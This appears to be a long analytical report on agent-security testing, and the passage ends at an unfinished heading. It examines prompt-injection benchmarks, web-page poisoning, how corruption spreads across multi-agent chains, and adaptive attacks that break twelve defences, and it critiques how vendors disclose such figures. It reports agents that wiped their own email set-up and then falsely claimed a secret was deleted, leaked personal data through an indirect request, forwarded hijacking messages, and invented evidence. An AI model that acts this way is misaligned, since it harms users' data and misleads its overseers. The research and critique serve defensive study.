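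Several defences that had done well on AgentDojo did badly on AgentDyn. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, so an injection can't add new steps. According to published results for AgentDojo, it stopped every attack and completed 54% of ordinary tasks. On AgentDyn, it again stopped every attack but completed no tasks. A filter from the company ProtectAI also stopped nearly all attacks, but it flagged helpful instructions as malicious, and agents using it completed at most one of the 60 tasks. A business would have to switch off either defence to get work done, which would expose it to the attacks the defence had blocked in the test.

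Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, remained usable, but attacks succeeded against it 9% of the time on AgentDyn, compared with 1.9% on the older AgentDojo benchmark. For GPT-4o without a defence, the success rate was lower on AgentDyn. Li and colleagues measured 38% there, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 58% on AgentDojo with the same style of attack.

The position of the injection may explain part of this drop. In one AgentDojo task, the injection appears in the main text of a personal website, as if the owner had written it, where an outside attacker usually couldn't put it. AgentDyn puts injections on web pages only in places such as advertisements, which outsiders can buy. Task length can also affect the rate. Attacks on GPT-4o worked best when tasks took around six steps, and the agent completed only 24% of users' tasks that took more than ten steps.

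AgentDyn also simplifies human approval. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example before requesting a code from the bank, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. Without that instruction, the agents would have completed fewer tasks, but the requests for confirmation would probably have stopped some attacks too. How many would depend on whether users read the requests before clicking "yes". Microsoft's red team often bypassed approval steps in real systems.

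A further problem is that developers have probably trained recent models on widely used attack templates, according to Li and colleagues. The standard attack succeeded only 0.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% against GPT-5.1. Attacks written specifically for AgentDyn did somewhat better, at 3% and 5.6%, but the researchers describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

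A model might also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would with a real user. An almost empty inbox, invented companies and web pages without any code are possible clues. The test will understate the danger if recognition makes the model more careful, and overstate it if the model carries out a harmful action because nothing in the environment seems real. AgentDyn removes some of these clues by using realistic web pages and GitHub's real notification address, but it changed the tasks, tools and data at the same time, so its results can't show whether recognition had any effect. To find out, testers would need to run the same attacks in two environments that differ only in these clues.

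### Why Salesforce measured both 80% and 23%

Testers can learn more about how a simplification affects results by changing it and keeping most other things the same. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, the study of planted web pages, comes close to this. Its attacks succeeded about 80% of the time in the controlled test and 22.9% in the more realistic one.

The researchers took 641 hard research questions and chose a wrong answer to each, using mistakes that other language models had made. For each question, they then had a model write a fabricated page that matched every detail in the question and confidently gave the wrong answer. The agents ran on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer exactly matched the planted one.

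The two tests differed only in how the page reached the agent. In the controlled test, the researchers inserted it directly into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. Which search they chose made little difference. In the more realistic test, they added the 641 fabricated pages to more than 100,000 clean documents and left the agent to find the right one. The 22.9% figure is for the larger model, and the smaller one followed a similar pattern.

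An attack like this has to pass two obstacles. The search must return the attacker's page, and the agent must then believe it. Zhang and colleagues express this as

chance of success = chance that the agent sees the page × chance that the page works once seen.

In Salesforce's controlled test, the agent always saw the page, so the 80% measures only how persuasive the page was. If the page was equally persuasive in the realistic test, the agent saw it for about 29% of questions (0.29 × 0.80 ≈ 0.23). The true share may be higher, since an agent that finds the page among genuine search results might trust it less. Either way, the drop from 80% to about 23% doesn't mean that the agents became much better at spotting false information.

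Zhang and colleagues measured how often an agent saw planted text and how often it then followed it. They simulated an attacker who adds a short recommendation for a non-existent product to a web page that anyone can edit, such as a Reddit thread. Across 460 questions about medical supplements, the agent saw the planted text 21.5% of the time and recommended the fake supplement in 46.5% of those cases, or 10% of all questions. On a group of narrower topics, where searches kept returning the same pages, the same agent saw the text 61% of the time and the overall rate was 31%. The agent was about equally easy to persuade in both tests, so most of the difference came from how often it saw the text, which depended on the topic.

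Even Salesforce's realistic test gave the attacker unusual advantages. The attacker knew the exact question, and the search tool ranked documents mainly by matching words, so a page written from the question was likely to appear near the top. When the researchers instead planted three pages per question, each supporting only one of the question's facts, the rate fell to 18.5%.

The questions were also very hard. Without any fabricated pages, the larger agent answered only 21.9% correctly. With the pages, its accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, to 9%, but 22.9% of its answers were the attacker's. So in many cases the attack probably replaced one wrong answer with another. An agent that could easily find the right answer might be harder to mislead. On the other hand, Salesforce planted only one page per question in its main test, and a determined attacker could publish dozens.

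Which test is more realistic can depend on the agent. For an agent that researches suppliers on the web, the 23% is probably the better guide. But the property-management office's agent reads every email it receives, so an attacker doesn't need a search engine to pick out the message, and in this respect the office is closer to the controlled test. Neither number gives the office's actual risk, because believing a false fact about a company is different from obeying an instruction to forward a lease.

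### How corruption spreads between agents

When agents rely on each other's work, how far an attack spreads also depends on which agents read from which. Suppose an attacker compromises one agent, and each handoff from a corrupted agent has an independent 87% chance of corrupting the agent that receives it. If ten other agents read directly from the compromised one, on average 87% of them become corrupted.

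Now suppose that the ten agents form a chain, in which each reads only the output of the agent before it. The corruption must survive every handoff along the way. It reaches the first agent with probability 0.87, the second with probability 0.87², or about 76%, and the tenth with probability 0.87^10, or about 25%. The average share of corrupted agents is

(0.87 + 0.87² + … + 0.87^10) / 10 ≈ 0.50.

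The headline figure has fallen from 87% to 50%, although the agents are just as susceptible as before. The chain would average 87% only if each handoff passed on the corruption about 97.5% of the time. Readers can therefore learn little about the agents from a figure like the widely repeated 87% unless the tester also describes how the agents were connected.

In real deployments, an agent may receive the same false information more than once, or check it against a second source before acting. If it receives the information twice, and each message independently has an 87% chance of corrupting it, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If it acts only when two separate sources agree, both messages have to succeed, and the chance falls to about 76%. A simulation without such cross-checks will overestimate the spread in an office that has them.

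The model also does not track time, so converting handoffs into hours requires knowing how often the agents act. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform where a timer wakes each agent every few minutes. In OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, the default interval is 30 minutes, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026).

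Suppose each agent in the chain checks for new work every 30 minutes, and their timers are not synchronised. A message then waits about 15 minutes on average at each handoff, so it takes around two and a half hours to reach the tenth agent. With a three-minute timer, it takes about 15 minutes. If all the agents run once a night, it takes ten nights. Corruption is equally likely to spread in all three cases, so the time this takes mostly reflects a setting the tester chose. Slower schedules also give staff more time to notice a problem, which a simulation without people leaves out.

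### Published measurements of spread

The arrangement of agents affects how often attacks succeed. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain et al., 2025) tested teams of four agents with simulated tools in five fields, including finance and healthcare. Its 300 attack cases include 50 indirect prompt injections. Averaged over ten models, these injections succeeded 27% of the time when a lead agent planned and assigned the work, and 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. With GPT-4o, the rates were 8% and 50%. *TAMAS* also gave the agents extra tools for carrying out the attacks. A real team might not have these, so the rates are probably higher than they would be with ordinary permissions.

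*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started a normal project, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix dangerous chemicals. They chose the recipient at random but excluded the manager, which had authority over the others, and the agent controlling the robot, which might have obeyed without passing the message on. The attack therefore usually had to spread from agent to agent to succeed.

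Without any defence, the simulated laboratory exploded in 23% of runs, averaged over five models with 36 runs each. The rate was 50% for GPT-4o mini and 14% for GPT-4 Turbo. These models are old, but the design shows why counting corrupted agents doesn't measure harm. Several agents might accept the false message and pass it on without it reaching the agent that operates the robot. The agents also reworded the message as they forwarded it, so the chance of passing on the corruption could change at each handoff.

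Peigné and colleagues also tested ways of stopping the spread. The most effective was to give each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request and warned the others, which reduced explosions to 10% of runs. Telling agents to beware of suspicious messages reduced explosions to 13%, but the agents then followed only 52% of unusual but harmless requests, down from 87%. A simulation that leaves out such defences will overstate the danger to a company that uses them, but a company may well decide not to use them because they make agents less cooperative.

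Microsoft's platform was closer to a real deployment. It had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, and they had built up weeks of conversations and reputations. In one test, researchers sent a single message asking an agent to reveal its user's private wallet data, choose another agent and forward the instructions to it. All six agents in the test group received the message, and each disclosed data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

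Microsoft Research's case study shows that an attack can spread through a small group of agents in minutes, but it gives no success rate for repeated attempts, so nobody can use it to estimate the probability in the chain model. Kavathekar and colleagues and Peigné and colleagues report how often attacks achieved their goal, but Peigné and colleagues' chemistry study measures spread in messages, not hours. None of the three studies measures the share of downstream decisions that go wrong over several hours, so none can confirm or refute the 87% claim.

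The agents' shared history on Microsoft's platform made some attacks easier and others harder. In one test, researchers got a trusted agent to post an accusation of suspicious behaviour against another agent, and persuaded a few others to support it. The post eventually drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. A simulation whose agents have no reputations would probably miss an attack like this. After earlier attacks had prompted discussion on the platform, however, one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, and others repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Agents can't learn from each other in this way if a tester resets them after every run.

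### Two weeks with real tools

Shapira and colleagues removed many of these simplifications at once. They ran six agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them real email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, permanent storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

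One failure depended on a missing tool and would probably not have happened in a simulation where the agent could delete emails. A researcher who didn't own the agent shared a secret with it and asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for doing so. When the researcher kept insisting, it suggested resetting its whole email account and, after she had agreed twice, wiped its own email set-up. Its owner then had to reinstall everything. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

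In another case, the researchers planted invented personal details in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused when asked directly for a Social Security number that one of the emails contained. When a researcher asked for the full email instead, the agent sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. A benchmark containing only the direct request would have recorded a success for the agent.

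Real tools also made the agents less capable. They needed a lot of help to set up their email accounts, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. Most of their actions began with a message from a person. An attack that relies on an agent working alone overnight might succeed in a simulation where scheduled tasks always run, but fail on a system like this one.

The researchers set out to show that serious failures were possible and did not try to estimate how often they occur. The realistic setup let participants attack any agent, in any way, for as long as they liked, so there is no fixed set of attempts from which to calculate a rate. With so few agents, the study could also miss some flaws entirely. If a flaw affected one agent in ten, a random group of six would contain no agent with that flaw about 53% of the time.

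The researchers also gave up much of their control over the conditions. The agents had different owners, models and conversation histories, and the team upgraded OpenClaw partway through the study. If a Kimi agent failed where a Claude agent didn't, the model might not explain the difference. Attacks were also hard to repeat from the same starting point, because the agents stored what had happened and could rewrite their own instructions. In AgentDyn, by contrast, a tester can run all 560 cases from the same starting point and repeat them with each defence.

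The agents still had more access than a careful business would give them. They had no restrictions on which tools they could use, and some had administrator rights on their machines, which probably made serious failures easier to produce. If the property-management office lets its agent read and answer email but not run commands, several of these failures could not happen there, although the agent could still send a tenant's bank details to the wrong person.

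Testers can keep some of this realism and still measure how often attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues sent their agents' queries to a real search engine and added the attacker's text only when the chosen page appeared in the results. The agents searched the live web, but the public never saw the false recommendation. The researchers could therefore run hundreds of questions and calculate how often each stage of the attack worked. Their method omits moderators, who might have removed the text, so the measured rate is probably too high. However, they always put the text at the end of the page, where some agents were less likely to read it. A real attacker might find a better place, so this choice could make the rate too low.

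## What vendors disclose and what they leave unpublished

Readers can allow for a test's simplifications only if the tester has described them. To judge a figure about agent security, they need to know the model and its version, the agent's software and permissions, the defences in place, the set of attacks, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the denominator, how many attacks failed, and who funded the test or sells something related to it.

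### Why each detail matters

Suppose a security company announces that it hijacked "a leading email agent" in 40% of its tests. If the company doesn't disclose the model and version, a property-management office can't tell whether the result applies to its own agent, which may run on a much more robust model. The office also needs to know which agent software was tested, because the choice of software made a large difference to attack success rates in the HarnessRisk benchmark.

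The vendor should list the permissions its test agent had, because some attacks may have relied on access that a customer's agent doesn't have. It should also state which defences were in place. Results from a test with the usual filters switched off don't describe the product as customers normally use it, and switching on optional filters makes the results too reassuring for customers who haven't bought them.

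To interpret a vendor's reported attack success rate, a reader needs to know how many attempts were made, how many different kinds of attack they included, and whether the vendor chose those attacks because they had already worked. The reader doesn't need the text of every attack. If a reported rate of 40% comes from two successes in five independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If it comes from 400 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the range is about 37% to 43%.

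Without the scoring rule, the office can't tell whether the agent sent a lease to a stranger or only started to. The denominator could be attempts, tasks or even successful attacks, and each gives the 40% a different meaning. A buyer also needs data on failed attacks to calculate any success rate and to see what the agent can resist.

A financial interest in a figure suggests which of the choices behind it to check first, but doesn't make the figure wrong. Advice on disclosure can also come from interested parties. F5's *AI security beyond the model*, which the testing company NSS Labs wrote with F5, AWS and Microsoft, tells buyers to expect vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and their trade-offs with false alarms. This is good advice, but the paper also urges buyers to demand independent testing, which NSS Labs sells.

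### How Adversa AI graded 100 agents

Adversa AI scored 100 agents for its AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) using vendors' documentation, published vulnerabilities and other people's research. It describes AIRQ as "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit", and it did not give any agent a hostile document. Tech Times said in the headline of *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document", a figure that comes from AIRQ.

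Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes how a series of AI programs collects public documents about each agent, turns them into a profile, assigns scores and checks the scores against the evidence. People then review anything the programs flagged and approve the final list.

Each agent gets a score from 1 to 10 for attack surface (how easy it is to compromise) and another for blast radius (how much damage a compromise could cause). Its defence score, from 0 to 15, is the sum of five factors worth up to 3 points each. Agents that score at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defence are "Fortified Leaders", and 11 of the 100 agents qualified.

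Another 33 agents also scored at least 7 for defence but scored below 5 for attack surface. So 44 agents had defences that Adversa considers adequate, but the 11% figure excludes these 33 because they were less exposed to attack. Help Net Security reported that only 11% of agents "pass the AI agent security bar", which in effect counts the 33 as failures.

The 11% also depends heavily on Adversa's choice of 5 as the cutoff for attack surface. AIRQ gives an attack surface score of at least 4.8 to any agent that reads content from outsiders, has access to private data and can send data out. Simon Willison, who named this combination the "lethal trifecta", pointed out that it lets attackers steal data through injected instructions. All but two of the 100 agents have it. Since 49 agents scored below 5, at least 47 of them must have scored between 4.8 and 5 if Adversa applied its published rules.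 With a cutoff of 4.8, between 42 and 44 agents would have been Fortified Leaders.

Adversa AI says it derived its thresholds from the scoring rules, not from the distribution it wanted, and that may well be true. But it also says two raters could give the same agent different scores. A difference of 0.2 points could roughly quadruple the headline figure.

Adversa AI argues that one hostile document "can compromise almost any agent in production" because nearly every agent has all three capabilities in the trifecta. This claim does not rest on the 11% figure. The trifecta check does not account for defences, so it shows that an attack has a way in and a way out, but not that it would succeed. At least nine of the 11 Fortified Leaders also have the trifecta, so by Adversa's reasoning a hostile document could compromise most of the agents that Tech Times counted as survivors.

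Like journalists, Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), the press release for the scorecard, overstates the result. It describes the 98% of agents with the trifecta as "critically vulnerable out of the box". The full report is more careful, noting that most confirmed real-world incidents are failures in connectors, software packages and other parts of the supply chain, and that researchers have demonstrated the dramatic injection attacks mainly in laboratories.

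Other coverage added errors. SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked* correctly named Adversa but wrongly described the agents as "tested". Netskope's *89% of AI Agents Are One Bad Document Away From Being Weaponized* (2026) apparently got its 89% by subtracting 11 from 100, which counts the 33 less exposed, well-defended agents as in danger. Netskope acknowledges that nobody has independently validated the method at scale, but presents its own security products as part of the answer.

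### What the AIRQ scores measure

AIRQ also combines its three scores into one, using the formula

AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5),

where *A* is attack surface, *B* is blast radius and *D* is defence. When *D* is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the AIRQ score is simply the blast radius. A higher score is supposed to be better, so between two agents with this level of defence, the one that could do more damage gets the better score.

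Adversa AI intends very limited agents to score low, because the score represents how much capability a company can safely adopt. But it recommends labelling a score below 3 "critical risk" and a score of 6 or more "minimal risk". Suppose the office restricts its agent to reading email and drafting replies, which gives it a blast radius of 2, and its defence score is 7. The agent's AIRQ score is then 2, or "critical risk". An equally well-defended agent with a blast radius of 8 would be "minimal risk". An office that wanted to avoid losing leases would do better to ignore the combined score and look at its parts.

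The defence score partly measures what vendors publish. A closed-source product with strong controls that outsiders can't verify gets at most 1 point per factor, or 5 in total, so it can't reach the threshold of 7. This gives vendors a reason to publish more, but a low score could reflect either weak defences or secrecy. The finding that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification has the same problem. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that verification here means "evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor docs". A defence that an outside laboratory had tested under a confidentiality agreement would presumably count as unverified.

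AIRQ scores only the default settings, so the office would get no credit for switching on an optional approval step. AIRQ also reports that sandboxing, which isolates an agent from the rest of a computer, cuts "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6. AIRQ ran no attacks, so this figure compares scores and doesn't show that sandboxed agents suffered fewer successful attacks.

Adversa AI calls AIRQ an "independent, vendor-neutral assessment", but all three named authors work at Adversa. The other contributors include staff from Cisco and CrowdStrike, which also sell security products, and people from the US standards agency NIST and several industry groups. The press release quotes two experts, Bill Stout and Ken Huang, in support of the project's rigour, but both are listed as contributors. AIRQ is therefore a vendor's assessment with outside contributors, and Adversa isn't justified in calling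 it independent. Adversa deserves credit for publishing its formulas, weights and thresholds, which allow an outsider to find the problems with the 11%.

### How many of Straiker's attacks failed?

Straiker, another company that sells protection for agents, did attack working products. Straiker (2026) reports that its researchers ran "thousands of adversarial scenarios" against coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and agents that businesses build for themselves. More than 1,700 exploits succeeded. In one, an ordinary-looking email made Perplexity's Comet browser agent wipe a user's Google Drive, without the user clicking anything. These results help the companies that have to fix the products.

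Neither the press release nor the report's methodology page, Straiker's *How We Know This Is Real*, states how many attempts failed. Assuming each scenario ran once, the success rate was 85% if "thousands" means 2,000 (about 300 failures) and 19% if it means 9,000 (about 7,300 failures). Both results fit what Straiker has published, but a buyer might react to them quite differently.

Straiker's best-known percentages are shares of successful attacks, so they don't show how often attacks succeed either. Straiker found that 91% of successful attacks on productivity agents, which handle things like email and documents, ended in "silent data exfiltration", meaning that data left without the user noticing. If 1% of all attacks on these agents succeed, about 0.9% of attacks silently steal data, but if 60% succeed, about 55% do. The same limitation applies to the finding that 36% of successful attacks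 on coding agents let the attacker run code on the developer's machine.

The press release makes clear that the headline numbers are shares of successful attacks, but the methodology page calls them "successful-attack rates against deployed agents under realistic conditions", which many readers would take to mean attack success rates.

The 91% also depends on what the researchers tried to do. If most of them set out to steal data, most of their successes would be thefts. Straiker says it prioritises finding new patterns across many agents over studying one agent in depth. This is a sensible way to discover flaws, but the resulting attacks may be very different from those criminals use.

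Some of the percentages may also come from far fewer than 1,700 exploits. Straiker's *The Enterprise's Quiet Failure Mode* breaks down successful attacks by the service involved, such as email (68.8%), shared drives (56.2%) and team chat (3.1%). The smallest total that fits all six of its percentages is 64 attacks. A separate breakdown of attacks on browser agents gives 1.85% for the rarest outcome, which matches one attack in 54, and the other percentages also fit a total of 54. The true totals could be larger, but Straiker doesn't state them, even though it gives percentages to two decimal places.

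Straiker does give its totals elsewhere. On the home page for its report *The Year Agents Entered The Workforce* (2026), Straiker reports finding at least one vulnerability in 4,242 of 17,651 servers that connect agents to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Readers can use these totals to check that the share is 24%. They also know what Straiker counted, though a vulnerable server isn't necessarily one that an attacker could exploit or that many people use.

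Straiker is also open about its commercial interest. The press release lists its products for testing and protecting agents and mentions a $64 million funding round. Straiker sells runtime monitoring, which tracks what an agent reads and does while it works, and the report calls this "the decisive control".

### The two reports compared

The table applies the disclosure list to AIRQ and to Straiker's press release and web report.

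| What an outsider needs | Adversa AI's AIRQ | Straiker's report |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Scores the whole product, not the model | Gives no versions |
| Agent software | Names each agent and publishes a profile | Names many products, but not the results for each |
| Permissions | Scores them from documents | Describes them in general terms |
| Defences in place | Default settings only | Not stated |
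| Attack set | None, as it ran no attacks | Ten categories, with some examples |
| Number of attempts | None | "Thousands" of scenarios |
| Scoring rule | Full formulas and weights | A severity scale, but no rule for what counts as success |
| Denominator | 100 agents | Successful attacks, usually without the total |
| Failed attacks | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Funding and interest | Press release names Adversa as leader, but the report calls the team independent | Stated openly |

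AIRQ discloses much more, but its 11% figure measures something different from what the headlines describe. Straiker's figures come from real attacks, and they would be considerably more useful if Straiker also published the number of attempts and failures.

AI laboratories often report prompt-injection results in a system card, a document about a model's tests that they release with the model. Some published results for Anthropic's products include details that Straiker leaves out. For example, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 include the number of attempts behind each rate, and those for Claude Code's Auto Mode include the number of scenarios and runs behind the 0.00% result.

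A system card still doesn't include everything the office needs to know. The office may buy its agent from a company that has added its own tools, permissions and filters, and a score for the model alone doesn't cover these. The laboratory also chooses which tests to include, and low attack success rates help it sell the model.

### How selective publication weakens a figure

Even a fully documented test can mislead if the vendor ran others and published only the most alarming result. How much it misleads depends on how likely the vendor would have been to publish an alarming figure anyway.

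Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that email agents have a severe security problem, and then a vendor publishes an alarming figure. If the vendor would publish such a figure with probability *a* when the problem is severe and *b* when it is not, the reader's belief should change to

0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

The values of *a* and *b* below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for agent security. Suppose first that *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.80. In 1,000 cases like this, the problem would be severe in 300, and the vendor would publish an alarming figure in 285 of those and in 560 of the other 700. So only 285 of the 845 alarming figures, or about 34%, would reflect a severe problem. Since 30% of all cases are severe, the reader learns almost nothing from an alarming figure, even though the vendor nearly always publishes one when the problem is severe.

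Suppose instead that *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.10, so the vendor misses more of the severe problems but rarely raises a false alarm. There would be 240 alarming figures about severe problems and 70 about the rest, and the reader's belief should rise from 30% to about 77%. The ratio of *a* to *b* determines how far the belief should rise from 30%, and it is about 1.2 in the first case and 8 in the second.

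A vendor can publish a misleadingly alarming result without inventing anything. Suppose it tries 20 combinations of attacks and products, and each has an independent 8% chance of producing an alarming result when the problem isn't severe. The chance of at least one alarming result is 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%. If the vendor had chosen one combination in advance and promised to publish the result whatever it was, the chance of a false alarm would have been 8%. The published test could be identical in both cases, so a reader needs to know how many others the vendor ran.

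In the first case, the reader would learn more from the vendor publishing nothing than from an alarming figure. If the vendor usually finds something alarming to publish and this time doesn't, the reader's belief should fall from 30% to about 10%. But people rarely notice when a vendor doesn't publish a report.

The same reasoning applies to reassuring figures from companies that sell agents. Vendors can reduce the problem by publishing results that weaken their own headline claims, as Salesforce did when it reported 23% alongside 80%.

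### A withdrawn figure about ransomware

A paper on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, shows how a commercial interest and a poor scoring rule can combine. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to criminals using AI. Two of its authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI-based product for assessing cyber risk.

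The percentage represents 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. The paper lists eight criminal groups that it calls "AI-enabled", and their attacks, from 815 by LockBit to 74 by Funksec, add up to 2,272. Siegel and colleagues therefore counted every attack by these groups, whether or not there was evidence that it involved AI. Under this rule, all of a group's attacks would count even if it had used a chatbot only once, to write a phishing email.

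The claim also grew stronger as it was restated. The analysis attributed attacks to groups that use AI, but the executive summary states that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. Safe Security's *Emerging Threats in Cybersecurity* told potential customers that AI was "responsible for automating over 80% of ransomware operations".

Several months later, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized the paper in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He wrote that incident responders' data point to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. He also objected that the paper cited US government advisories as evidence that groups used AI when the advisories never mentioned it. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked the paper's methods.

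The title page showed that two authors worked for Safe Security. But Beaumont complained that the paper didn't disclose that Michael Siegel, the lead author, and other MIT academics sat on the company's advisory board. Socket's *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* adds that companies pay to collaborate on working papers with the MIT programme that published this one. A reader who saw MIT's name could easily have assumed that the academic authors had no ties to the company.

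MIT removed the paper from its website and said it was preparing a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Critics could challenge the 80% figure in detail because the paper had named the groups, counted their attacks and cited its evidence. Showing what was wrong would have been much harder if the paper had published only the figure.

### What vendors can reasonably withhold

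Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. Criminals could have copied the email that wiped a Google Drive if Straiker had released it before Perplexity could respond. Prompt injection is also harder to fix than most software flaws. Adversa AI argues that no filter can reliably separate an agent's data from its instructions, so a published attack might remain useful to criminals for a long time.

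This justifies withholding the wording of an attack, the exact rules of a filter and sometimes the name of a product until its maker has had time to act, but not how many attempts were made, how many failed or how many kinds of attack were tried. Success rates for each product are a harder case because they would help criminals choose targets as well as customers choose products. The organisers of the public attack competition found a reasonable compromise by publishing success rates by model and giving the full data to two government bodies.

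Customer confidentiality is another legitimate concern. A company that tests the property-management office's agent shouldn't publish the office's name, its leases or a detailed description of its network. But the company could report that the agent could read and send email, that the standard filters were on and that no human had to approve the agent's actions. If even this might identify a customer, the company could combine results from several customers.

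Vendors can study attack records spanning many months and agents that work with real customers' data, which academics can't. This access makes their evidence valuable, but it also makes disclosure more important, because outsiders who lack it can't repeat the tests. When details are too sensitive to publish, a vendor can show them to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

Sometimes a vendor can't give a meaningful number of attempts, because a researcher exploring a product may try an idea, change it halfway through and combine it with another, as the participants did in the two-week study of agents with real tools. The vendor could instead report how many people took part and how long they spent, and list the flaws they found without percentages. To publish a percentage, it has to define an attempt, and no duty to users or customers prevents it from publishing that definition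 and the total number of attempts.

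## Independent retests and recorded incidents

Outsiders can check a vendor's reasoning when the vendor publishes its attempts, failures and scoring rule. They need an independent retest, or evidence of the same failure in real use, to learn whether the result holds up.

### Three ways to repeat a test

Suppose a vendor reports that injected emails hijacked an agent like the property-management office's in 10% of attempts. If an outsider reruns the vendor's code on the same agent and also gets about 10%, the vendor probably ran its test and counted the successes correctly. But the rerun would repeat any mistake in the code, such as a scoring rule that counts refusals as successful attacks.

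The outsider could also try the same attacks on other agents to see whether only one product has the weakness. Another option is to test the claim without the vendor's code, using new attacks, tasks and scoring. If two teams build their tests separately and both find that emails can hijack such agents, they are unlikely to have made the same mistake. If they disagree, they may struggle to work out why, because almost everything about their tests differs.

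The attack success rate measured for Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, depends heavily on how the test is repeated. Rerunning AgentDojo's ready-made attacks would probably confirm the published rate of about 2%, while Li and colleagues measured 9% on AgentDyn's longer tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a 96% success rate on AgentDojo, using a program that searched for injections suited to this particular defence.

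An exact rerun of an agent test is often impossible because developers withdraw old models and change the instructions and filters around current ones, sometimes without telling customers. An outsider who can't see a product's system prompt can't rebuild last month's version of the product. Some testers also have access that others lack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for instance, can ask developers to switch off filters that apply to every customer.

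Two tests of the same attack can also produce different results by chance. If an attack's true success rate is 10% and two teams each try it 50 times, each team has about a 94% chance of seeing between two and nine successes, so one could report 4% and the other 18% without either making a mistake. Agents take many steps, and Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that a small difference early in a run can lead to a very different outcome. They recommend running each task several times and reporting the worst result, the spread and the frequency of serious failures as well as the average.

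Security tests also go out of date as developers fix flaws and train models on published attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with people's shopping habits. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed and regularly adding new ones.

### Twelve defences against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues, a group drawn mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve defences, including Meta SecAlign. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. For each defence, the researchers followed the original test procedure but chose an adaptive attack that they thought likely to work.

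| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
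| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check on the model | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The researchers also ran AgentDojo's ready-made attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and those attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. With different attacks, the same team succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark, so most of the difference must come from the attacks. Repeating only the ready-made attacks would have confirmed the 1% figure and missed how vulnerable the defenses were to other attacks.

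Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. On a selected group of scenarios, the search program broke 69% and the participants collectively broke all of them, though a scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded.

These rates don't predict what would happen to the property-management office. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave the search program each filter's confidence score after every try. Someone emailing the office wouldn't see that score, and might be noticed long before sending a thousand emails. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who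 may make up most of those an office faces.

The researchers also warn against using their rates to rank the defences, because they did not test them all in the same way. Several of them had an interest of their own, having helped to develop CaMeL, a defence that fixes an agent's plan before it reads outside data and was not among the twelve tested. But researchers from Google DeepMind also helped to show that Model Armor, a Google product, fails. The paper gives a buyer good reason to put little weight on a near-zero rate from any defence's own developers, including CaMeL's, until skilled outsiders have tried to break it.

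### The 2025 public competition

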